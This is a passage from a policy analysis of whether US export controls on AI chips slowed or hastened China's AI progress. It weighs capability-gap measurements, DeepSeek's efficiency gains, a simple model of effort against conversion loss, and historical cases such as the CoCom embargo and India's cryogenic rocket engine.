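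The risk of a ban can make a domestic supplier worth paying for. Suppose a phone maker would lose $100 million if a ban caught it without a domestic supplier, and keeping one costs $10 million in testing and poorer performance. If the phone maker thinks a ban has a 5% chance, its expected loss is $5 million, so it stays with foreign chips. At 20%, the expected loss is $20 million, and the domestic supplier is worth the money. The supplier then gets orders, revenue and feedback, even though its product has not improved. YMTC's 2019 campaign shows that companies act on this risk before any ban applies to them.

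Huawei may benefit in the same way. It expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Epoch notes that demanding customers find faults in the software that runs the chips, as American AI companies have long done for Nvidia. Epoch considers this process immature at Huawei because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

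It is harder to say how much of the shift the controls caused. American toolmakers told CSIS that Chinese customers were designing out their equipment, and that this had significantly slowed their sales growth in China. But CSIS concedes that comprehensive data on localisation do not exist. Some of the new customers also had to buy Chinese chips, because Beijing requires them in state-funded data centres and has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200.

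Some popular evidence is weaker still. Hale's (2026) *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relies on Morgan Stanley data, cited by the South China Morning Post, on 229 share listings on Shanghai's technology-focused Star Market. A listing shows that a company found investors, which is closer to effort than to output. Listings also depend on regulators, who have been encouraging chip and AI companies to list. Technology companies raised $15.7 billion from mainland listings in 2023 but only $2.7 billion in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound*. China's chip suppliers are unlikely to have done that much worse in 2024.

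Denial also deprives domestic suppliers, which it is supposed to help, of foreign components and expertise. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy critical American components and hire American experts. Foreign toolmakers also helped Chinese chipmakers plan and troubleshoot advanced factories, and sometimes did contract research for them. The 2022 rules stopped much of this.

CSIS's paper on equipment makers offers a plausible account of the combined effect. The controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened Chinese buyers but left Chinese toolmakers free to get foreign help. By 2022 buyers were already about as eager to buy Chinese tools as they could be, so the new rules mostly cut off that help. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers fits this account, since it grew very fast throughout but more slowly after 2021, though stockpiling of foreign machines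 could also explain the slowdown. If the account is right, Chinese toolmakers gained most while a ban was only a threat.

Extra customers can do little to raise AI chip production in the short run, because the factories already have more orders than they can fill. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* therefore argues that American chip sales would add to China's total compute instead of replacing Chinese production. The same reasoning implies that a ban removes foreign chips without adding many Chinese ones at first.

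The extra revenue can still pay for factories and research that raise output later. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch, Chinese memory production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output, but only 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

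## Frontier AI capability and how to tell whether it has come sooner

Huawei's chips supply a tiny fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's do, but Chinese developers still do most of their work on American-designed chips, which helps explain why the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. This reliance also makes Chinese models a poor test of the claim that the controls sped China up, unless "sped up" is defined carefully.

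### Four meanings of "faster"

"China is getting to frontier AI faster" can refer to any of these:

- Level: how well China's best models do today on a fixed set of tests.
- Rate of improvement: how much that score rises in a year.
- Gap: how many months ago the leading country had a model as good as China's best today.
- Threshold date: when China first has a model that can do some particular thing, such as break into a company's network unaided.

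AI capability has risen in every country that builds frontier models, so a rise alone is weak evidence that it came sooner than it otherwise would have. The rate of improvement is more informative, but a follower's rate depends heavily on the leader, because followers read the leader's research and imitate its products. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the world's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without that technique improved by 6 points a year.

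Suppose a leader improves by 6 points a year for two years and by 14 a year after that, while a follower stays exactly six months behind:

| End of year | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's gain that year | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 103 | | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 112 | 109 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 126 | 119 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 140 | 133 | 14 | 7 | 6 |

The follower's yearly gain more than doubles, and it reaches a score of 119 eight months sooner than it would have at its old pace. But it is still six months behind the leader, and the gap in points has grown. If the leader had banned chip sales at the end of year 2, the follower's progress would have sped up right afterward for unrelated reasons.

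A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival should track the gap between them, but if it fears the rival gaining a particular ability, it should track the date the rival reaches that threshold. That date can come sooner even if the gap stays the same.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI calculates the gap from its index, with data up to December 2025. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. Its later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from another Chinese developer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports tests of both models on hacking skills alone.

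| Measured by | Chinese model | About as good as | Gap | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date since 2023 | | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Many subjects |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months | Five subjects |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Four subjects |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Short hacking tasks |
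| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | Long simulated attacks |

CAISI uses a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ−δ))). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, which puts 35 models and 16 sets of tests on one scale. Each 400-point increase in a model's score multiplies its odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed roughly 93% of the time.

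The choice of tests matters at least as much as the statistics. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. CAISI, which fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, put V4 Pro level with an American model about eight months old. The two models are only 3 percentage points apart on one set of school mathematics problems (100% against 97%), but 34 points apart on PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites programs in another programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so developers cannot train their models on its tasks.

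This is also why popular claims of near parity are so uninformative. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) takes a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% and called that the lowest on record, which it can't be if both numbers measure the same thing. Both numbers describe a difference in performance level, and how much time that represents depends on the test. A 3% gap could mean a few weeks on a test where scores are rising fast, or a year on one where every good model already scores close to the maximum.

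UK AISI's estimated gap of 4 to 7 months is smaller than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models from January to September 2025. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several simulated networks. A full attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute regards the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warns against drawing conclusions about anything except hacking, and thinks its set-up slightly understates the Chinese models' ability because it did not tune them for the tests.

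UK AISI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which stay on the developer's servers. Both open models it tested are Chinese and the closed ones they matched are American, so the result also serves as a comparison between countries. That comparison would not include a better Chinese model that stayed closed.

Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison and finds that open-weight models have been four months behind since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. At a trend of 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months of progress. Leading developers tend to release big improvements all at once, so the gap in points can jump in a day while the gap in months stays the same. Dividing the gap in points by the yearly trend can therefore give a figure that is off by several months.

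The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it trailed the strongest American models at cyberattacks. In a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the American models got to step 28.5. In tests on 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while the American models managed it on 20 on average. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reached its conclusion partly because Kimi K3 beat the newest American models in tests of web-page coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The cyber results are preliminary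 and come from few tests, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that America's lead is gone.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. Most of this debate uses the backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to match the leader's best model today. By the backward measure, Kimi K3 is about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. But if the trend for Chinese models continues, China would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release. These are one pseudonymous commentator's estimates from partial data, and the forward figure is a forecast. Still, when the leader is speeding up, the backward measure understates how long the follower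 will need to catch up.

All these gaps are also measured between release dates. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the published one.

It isn't clear which way the gap is moving. UK AISI found it narrowing on hacking. In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder notes that CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, while the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed it roughly constant, and suspects CAISI of a political agenda. CAISI's next report showed a smaller gap, which doesn't fit that suspicion well. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an Epoch estimate of 6 to 7 months between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and warned that the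 gap could grow to nine months. Together, the measurements put China roughly half a year behind for most of the period since 2023, and they vary more between methods than over time.

### Whose chips Chinese developers use

How much of this progress Chinese hardware produced is a separate matter. Estimates exist for most of the sources of Chinese firms' compute, though they cover different dates:

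| Origin | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Stock at the end of 2025, estimated by Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | About 1 million | Capacity at the end of 2026, projected by the Institute for Progress before the November rule |
| Made in China | 880,000 | Huawei's output in 2026 alone, estimated by Epoch AI |

Legal imports, such as the H800 and later the H20, make up much of the remainder. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, says Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

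China's total AI compute is easier to guess than its parts. Epoch's estimate of smuggled compute was about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Wang estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. If the projected 1 million is that 30%, the total at the end of 2026 is about 3.3 million. Nvidia makes about seven times as much in 2026 alone. These sources may not count the same things, so the results are only reliable as orders of magnitude.

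Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented capacity to nearly triple in 2027, to 2.8 million. The rule restricts renting, the route that was expected to grow fastest.

Because Chinese developers use so much American-designed hardware, a successful Chinese model is mainly evidence that the denial was incomplete. A model trained on rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia shows what Chinese engineers can do with those chips. It doesn't show how they would do without them, let alone that they did better because Washington tried to stop them.

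Critics of the controls sometimes conflate these two points. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) documents how Chinese companies got restricted chips by stockpiling, buying through subsidiaries and on the black market, and renting, and concludes that hardware controls are futile. If so, the controls did little to slow China. But the more easily companies got around the controls, the less effect the controls had in either direction, and the harder it is to credit them with speeding China up.

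### The DeepSeek case

The best-known argument that denial helped is based on DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American technology shares fell sharply. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* called the models a stark illustration of why the controls may be accelerating China's progress. The reasoning is that engineers who cannot get enough chips learn to do more with each one.

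Allen explains in *Written Testimony*, to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that DeepSeek calculated its training cost by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before, the refinement afterwards and the cost of serving users, so comparing it with an American company's whole development budget is a mistake.

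The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with a slower link. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* points out that the controls only took full effect when the October 2023 extension covered the H800, which DeepSeek could import legally until then. Chips last for years, so a model that appeared 14 months after the extension could still have been trained on chips bought before it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also lists smuggling, stockpiling and weak oversight of TSMC as gaps in the controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the technical breakthroughs were genuine, but that the success also partly reflected failures in how Washington carried out its earlier controls.

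DeepSeek combined several methods to save compute and memory:

- Mixture of experts. The model consists of many specialised parts, and each word passes through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) but uses about 37 billion for any one word.
- Low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and which the chip processes faster.
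- Latent attention. While it writes, a model has to keep a record of the text so far. DeepSeek found a way to store a compressed version of that record, which saves memory.
- Overlapping communication. DeepSeek scheduled the work so that chips exchange results while they are still calculating, which hides much of the delay from a slow link.

Overlapping communication is the method most likely to have resulted from the controls, because the 2022 rules imposed the slow link that it works around. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* gives DeepSeek's work on this bottleneck much of the credit. The other methods save money on any chip, so a company with plenty of H100s would want them too. Mixture of experts is also much older than the controls.

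### Did scarcity produce the efficiency?

AI was getting more efficient long before anyone restricted chips. According to RAND's article, as carried by The Wire China, the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months over 12 years. Most of those years came before October 2022, and much of the work came from companies that could buy any chip they wanted.

DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. On that trend, the compute needed halves every eight months, so V3 should have needed about a sixth as much as GPT-4 to match it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and V3 took 3.4 × 10^24, which is almost exactly a sixth. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by much less than the comparison between $5.6 million and American budgets suggested.

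Epoch's table of later models gives the scarcity argument more support:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
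| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used nearly 90 times the compute of R1 and scored slightly lower. Alibaba's Qwen3 outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out a month later and used the same amount of compute. Chinese developers seem to get more out of each operation. The comparison is uncertain, because Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI gives gpt-oss-120b away, so it has a reason to keep its best methods for the models it sells. The highest score in the table still belongs to a model that used far more compute than any of the Chinese ones.

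Chinese firms also borrowed many of their efficiency methods. Tencent trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s in 2024. Gupta and colleagues examined its published code and found a number format that Google had introduced, Microsoft's software for splitting a model across many chips, and Nvidia's system for letting chips read each other's memory directly. They also note that American university laboratories, which are short of chips because they lack money, use similar methods. Scarcity therefore probably does push people towards efficiency, but the methods they use often come from companies that had plenty of chips.

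Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, offer broader evidence. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them with little compute, relative to research elsewhere. Around the dates of major US measures, Chinese developers also made more copies of openly published language-model code, with an average rise of 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 among American developers. This evidence is correlational. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rules and changed what AI researchers everywhere worked on, though that alone wouldn't explain why China's response was so much larger. The study is also about what Chinese researchers worked on, which can change without their models arriving any sooner.

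Even if scarcity makes engineers more efficient, AI capability comes sooner only if that gain outweighs the loss of chips. Roughly, what a developer can train depends on its number of chips multiplied by what it gets out of each. Suppose a ban takes away two thirds of a company's chips, and the company doubles what each remaining chip achieves. It ends up with two thirds of its original capacity, and would have needed to triple its efficiency to break even. DeepSeek also published its methods, so a rival that still has all its chips can double its own output by copying them. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, similarly told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute aren't substitutes.

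Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which has little to do with clever engineering. A developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants Congress to act on this, so it has an interest in a large estimate. scaling01 accepts that distillation happens, since Anthropic has repeatedly traced it to Chinese laboratories, but thinks outsiders don't know how much it helps.

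The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at ordinary tasks. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, which would leave fewer answers to copy. To the extent that distillation accounts for Chinese progress, the apparent efficiency in Epoch's table comes partly from compute that American companies paid for. A developer that learns from another's answers also needs the other to develop a capability first.

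Chinese executives describe the shortage as a handicap. After the November 2026 rule on rented chips, Tencent said that it might need longer to develop a future version of its Hunyuan model, and its president, Martin Lau, told investors, "It sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times. Lau seems unlikely to have invented the delay, because it was bad news for the shareholders paying for the model, although an executive may like having someone else to blame.

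How developers spend their own money is better evidence than what they say. DeepSeek, the company that supposedly gained most from scarcity, went back to Nvidia when it could not train R2 on Huawei's chips. But by November 2026 DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei hardware, and Alibaba's chief executive said the next Qwen models were being trained on the company's own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Those models will be the first good test of what Chinese developers can do at the frontier without American chips.

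## How effort turns into capability, and when denial delays or hastens it

When Chinese companies are denied foreign chips and train their models on Chinese ones, more money and engineers go into the work than otherwise would, but each yuan and each engineer achieves less. Whether the denial hastens or delays a given capability in China depends on which effect is larger and how both change over the years.

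### A simple model

Suppose that a country's progress in a year equals its effort multiplied by its conversion rate. Denial raises effort by a fraction e and lowers the conversion rate by a fraction d. The country then progresses faster than it would have without the denial only if (1 + e)(1 − d) is greater than 1. To break even, effort has to rise by d/(1 − d), which grows much faster than d:

| Loss of conversion (d) | Rise in effort needed to break even |
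|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 150% |
| 80% | 400% |

In a hypothetical case, a country would gain 100 units of capability a year without denial. Denial raises its effort by 30% but initially lowers the rate at which effort turns into capability by 40%. As the country's own suppliers improve, that loss shrinks by 10 percentage points a year.

| Year | Conversion loss | Progress that year | Total with denial | Total without denial | Difference |
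|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 78 | 78 | 100 | −22 |
| 2 | 30% | 91 | 169 | 200 | −31 |
| 3 | 20% | 104 | 273 | 300 | −27 |
| 4 | 10% | 117 | 390 | 400 | −10 |
| 5 | 0% | 130 | 520 | 500 | +20 |

With the denial, the country reaches 300 units after 3.2 years instead of 3, and 500 units after 4.85 years instead of 5. Its total catches up with what it would have been without the denial after about 4.3 years, at 433 units. The denial therefore delays any capability that takes fewer than 433 units and hastens any that takes more. If the loss stayed at 40%, the country would gain 78 units a year, need 6.4 years to reach 500, and fall further behind every year.

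Year 3 would confuse an observer, because the country improves faster than it would have without the denial, gaining 104 units that year. But its total is still 27 units lower than it would have been, and it needs another year and four months to make up the difference.

The order of the losses matters too. A country with a stockpile of foreign parts loses little at first and more as the parts run out. If the same five losses came in reverse, from 0 up to 40%, the country would again have 520 units after five years, but it would reach 300 after only 2.5 years, and the denial would seem to have backfired completely. If the loss then stayed at 40%, the country would fall behind before the end of the sixth year. China's position in high-bandwidth memory looks a little like this, because Huawei has been using up its foreign stockpile.

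The model tends to overstate what extra effort achieves, because it assumes that doubling effort doubles progress. In practice, the second billion spent usually achieves less than the first. If progress grew with the square root of effort, a country would need 178% more effort to make up for a 40% loss, instead of 67% more. The model also treats e and d as independent, although a government may spend more because results are poor.

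### What raises effort

The theory of induced innovation gives a reason to expect more inventive effort after a ban. John Hicks, a British economist, argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when labour or capital becomes more expensive relative to the other, the change itself encourages inventions that use less of it. On this view, engineers who are short of AI chips should look for ways to use fewer of them. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research did move in that direction after 2022.

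The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that firms want to cut total costs and have no reason to care which input they save. By that reasoning, an engineer who could halve the compute a model needs would have wanted to do so even when chips were plentiful. The usual reply is that engineers have limited time, so a shortage affects which savings they look for first.

Daron Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) distinguishes two incentives for inventors, high prices and large markets. A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chip designers both, since their competitors' products disappear and the customers remain. His *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010) shows that scarcity of an input encourages technologies that replace it but discourages those that work best when it is plentiful.

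Some AI technologies save chips, and others need large numbers of them. Compressing a model saves chips, so a shortage makes it more valuable. A training method that pays off only in enormous runs is worth little to a company that lacks the chips for them, so its engineers have less reason to invent one. Denial can therefore change what a country invents without making it invent more. The engineers who work on compression may also be drawn away from other AI research.

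Some firms do raise their total research effort. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that Chinese firms affected by a 2007 American rule increased their research spending by 49.1%. If e were 49.1%, it would offset a conversion loss of up to 33%.

### What lowers the conversion rate

Money cannot quickly replace some inputs, such as the lithography machines in a chip factory. If a product needs a machine the country cannot buy, d is close to 100% until somebody builds a substitute, and then it may drop suddenly. A country without EUV lithography would be lucky to see the steady decline from 40% to zero in the invented case.

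Learning by doing reduces the loss over time. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about a fifth each time a factory's cumulative output doubled. At that rate, a manufacturer halves its labour per unit when its cumulative output has grown nearly ninefold. Early doublings come quickly, so a new supplier with assured customers can improve fast. But the leading foreign supplier is learning too, and Nvidia's output is so much larger that Huawei may cut its costs for years without catching up.

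The Cold War provides evidence about how losing foreign help affects a country's technology. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies jointly embargoed advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of that embargo and its lessons for China, cites several estimates of its effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet purchases and espionage had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

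These estimates are hard to reconcile if they describe the same lead. Mountain also had a professional interest in believing that the controls worked, and the later Pentagon figure supported the case for stricter enforcement. Philip Hanson, the historian whose study the article treats as authoritative, was more cautious. He thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

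Denial hurt the Soviet Union less because Western technology leaked. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were seeking foreign technology, and Western firms sold some of it willingly. But Soviet industry made poor use of what it got. By the time engineers had copied and equipped a Western plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three turns counterclockwise.

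*Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread technology, even technology it already had. That part of its low conversion rate would have existed without the embargo, so it does not belong in d. The Soviet chemical industry also gives some support to the view that denial helps the target, because imported plants had left Soviet managers dependent on foreigners.

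According to the article, Chinese firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology. A country that learns a lot from foreign suppliers loses more when they leave, but it is also better able to replace them.

### A test case: India's cryogenic rocket engine

In the early 1990s the United States kept India from acquiring the technology to make a cryogenic rocket engine, and India went on to build one. Such an engine burns liquid hydrogen, which has to stay at about −253°C, and liquid oxygen, which has to stay at about −183°C. According to The Wire's *Why ISRO’s New Engine and Mk III Rocket Are Reasons to Forget*, the exhaust leaves at 4.55 kilometres a second, against 3.42 for the liquid fuel India was already using, so the same weight of fuel gives more push. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted the engine for the top stage of a new rocket, the GSLV, which would launch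 the two-tonne communications satellites that India was paying foreign agencies to launch.

ISRO had studied cryogenic engines on and off since 1971. According to Frontline, an Indian news magazine, ISRO estimated in the late 1980s, based on other countries' experience, that developing one from scratch would take about 15 years and importing the technology would cut this to six. In January 1991 it signed a 2.35 billion rupee ($128 million) contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet commercial space agency, for two finished rocket stages and the technology to make more.

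Washington objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit the spread of missile technology. Nobody uses cryogenic engines in missiles, but American officials worried that India would learn how to join rocket stages. In May 1992 the United States barred trade with both organisations for two years, according to the US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992). It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, a $400 million deal for the International Space Station and access to the commercial launch market. Russia told India in July 1993 that it would not hand over the technology, and it suspended the contract that October, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

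Russia then agreed to sell India seven finished stages without the technology to make them, so India lost most of the help it had expected in learning to build the engine.

ISRO started its own engine project in April 1994, according to The Hindu. Over the years, officials gave several forecasts of when India would have such an engine, as Frontline, The Hindu and SpaceNews (2007) reported:

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied date |
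|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 15 years from scratch | About 2003 |
| Late 1980s | 6 years with imported technology | About 1994 |
| January 1990 | 8 years, or less with imported technology | 1998 |
| July 1993 | About 4 years | 1997 |
| November 2007 | A flight the next year | 2008 |

The Indian engine failed on its first flight in April 2010. It first succeeded on 5 January 2014, the government told the Lok Sabha (*Cryogenic Technology*, 2014).

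How much of the delay came from the denial depends on how long the import would have taken. ISRO expected the imported technology to produce an Indian engine in six years. India's own project took 19 years and nine months, so if ISRO was right, the project moved at about 30% of the pace the import would have allowed. Nobody has measured India's additional effort, but if it was 30%, as in the invented case, the conversion loss must have averaged 77%. ISRO's forecasts were usually too optimistic, and if the import had taken 12 years instead, the loss would be 53%. Both figures are far above the 23% loss that a 30% rise in effort can offset.

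The denial was only one cause of the delay that these figures attribute entirely to it. In November 1994 Indian police arrested S. Nambi Narayanan, a leading rocket engineer, on spying charges, and the Supreme Court did not clear him until 1998. He told the newspaper Deccan Chronicle that his arrest set the rocket back by several years (*How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project*). ISRO had also neglected the technology earlier. In the mid-1970s it declined a French company's offer of a cryogenic engine for 10 million rupees because it wanted to concentrate on another engine. A decade later, France asked for a thousand times that price.

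Much of the time went on testing, which money can speed up only so far. By June 2003, one engine had run for more than 3,000 seconds over 11 endurance tests, according to the Press Information Bureau's *First Hot-Test of Cryogenic Stage by Year-End*. ISRO first tested the complete stage for the length of a flight in November 2007. In the 2010 flight, a fuel pump shut down after running normally for about a second. Redesigning the pump and testing the engine in a vacuum chamber that simulated space took ISRO until 2013. At one point its chairman did not rule out asking Russia for more help, according to Clark's *India may seek international help on cryogenic engine* (2010).

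The denial was also incomplete. India had received some technology before Russia withdrew, and ISRO modelled its engine entirely on the Russian one, according to Frontline's *Russian route*. Thakur (2014) writes in *Indigenous Cryogenic Technology* that Indian companies were to build it from drawings based on Soviet documents. ISRO therefore had papers and finished engines to study, but still needed 16 years to reach a first flight. It had less contact with people who had built such an engine.

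An earlier project suggests how valuable that contact was. When ISRO acquired the technology for the French Viking engine, about 35 of its engineers did 100 person-years of work in France. India turned the design into its Vikas engine, which powers a stage of its most reliable rocket. Because ISRO had already learned to make an imported engine, the project also weakens the idea that the Soviet deal would have left India dependent. Under the 1991 plan, ISRO also meant to replace the Soviet stages with identical Indian ones.

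ISRO had put aside its own engine for the Soviet deal and returned to developing one when the deal collapsed. There is therefore some truth in The Wire's view that the denial was a blessing in disguise because it set India on the path to self-reliance. But India had approved and funded a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine in November 1990, before the sanctions and even before the Soviet contract. In 1995–96 the rocket took almost half of India's $330 million space budget, according to Flight International, but it is unclear how much of that was additional effort. Some of the money went abroad, as ISRO spent 3.92 billion rupees on Russian engines and stages, according to the government's statement to Parliament.

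Those purchases gave India the capability before it was self-sufficient. The GSLV first flew in April 2001 with a Russian stage, nearly 13 years before the Indian engine worked. The rocket was unreliable. Frontline counts two successes in six flights with Russian stages, and attributes two of the failures to the Russian engine or stage.

India could also hire other countries' rockets. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016) finds that foreign rockets launched 12 of the 18 communications satellites India put into service from 2000 to 2016. Three others, which had cost 6.1 billion rupees, sat idle or waited six to seven years for the Indian rocket. The auditor blames the space department's poor planning in getting the satellites approved before the rocket was ready.

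India's case is therefore good evidence that denial can delay a technology for years, even when the denied country has money and a finished example to copy. It is weaker evidence about AI. India relied on a single state agency, ISRO, whereas many Chinese companies compete to make chips. On the other hand, ISRO was copying a fixed design, an engine Russian engineers had developed for a cancelled Soviet moon lander, while Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with an industry that keeps improving.

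### Why the date of decisive AI matters

A government that delays a rival now but makes it more independent later has to judge which period matters more. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* treats this as the core of the dispute over chip controls. If AI that transforms economies and military power comes within two or three years, the controls could stop China from using it on a large scale when that counts most. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably learn to make its own advanced chips, and American companies will have lost revenue. The think tank places Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted very powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, on the first side. It places the technology analyst Ben Thompson among those who doubt that the controls would work over a longer period.

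In the invented case, a policymaker might think decisive AI will arrive either at the end of year 2, when denial has left the rival 31 units behind, or at the end of year 5, when it has put the rival 20 units ahead. If every unit matters equally, denial sets the rival back on average only if the early date has a probability above 39%. If the later date were year 10 instead, and the rival kept up its extra effort with no further loss of conversion, it would be 170 units ahead by then, and the early date would need a probability above about 85%.

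Such a calculation probably understates the value of an early delay. If AI systems begin to do much of AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, so 31 units in year 2 might be worth more than 170 in year 10.

It may also overstate the later harm, because a self-sufficient rival is not necessarily further ahead in AI. The controls will have hastened China's AI only if its domestic industry gives Chinese developers more compute than open trade would have, and enough more to make up for the lost years.

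A government can lift its controls, but the factories that the rival built in response remain, and so do the engineers who learned to run them. Lifting the controls could even help the rival by restoring foreign supplies while its own industry keeps running. But renewed imports might also take customers away from the rival's domestic suppliers.

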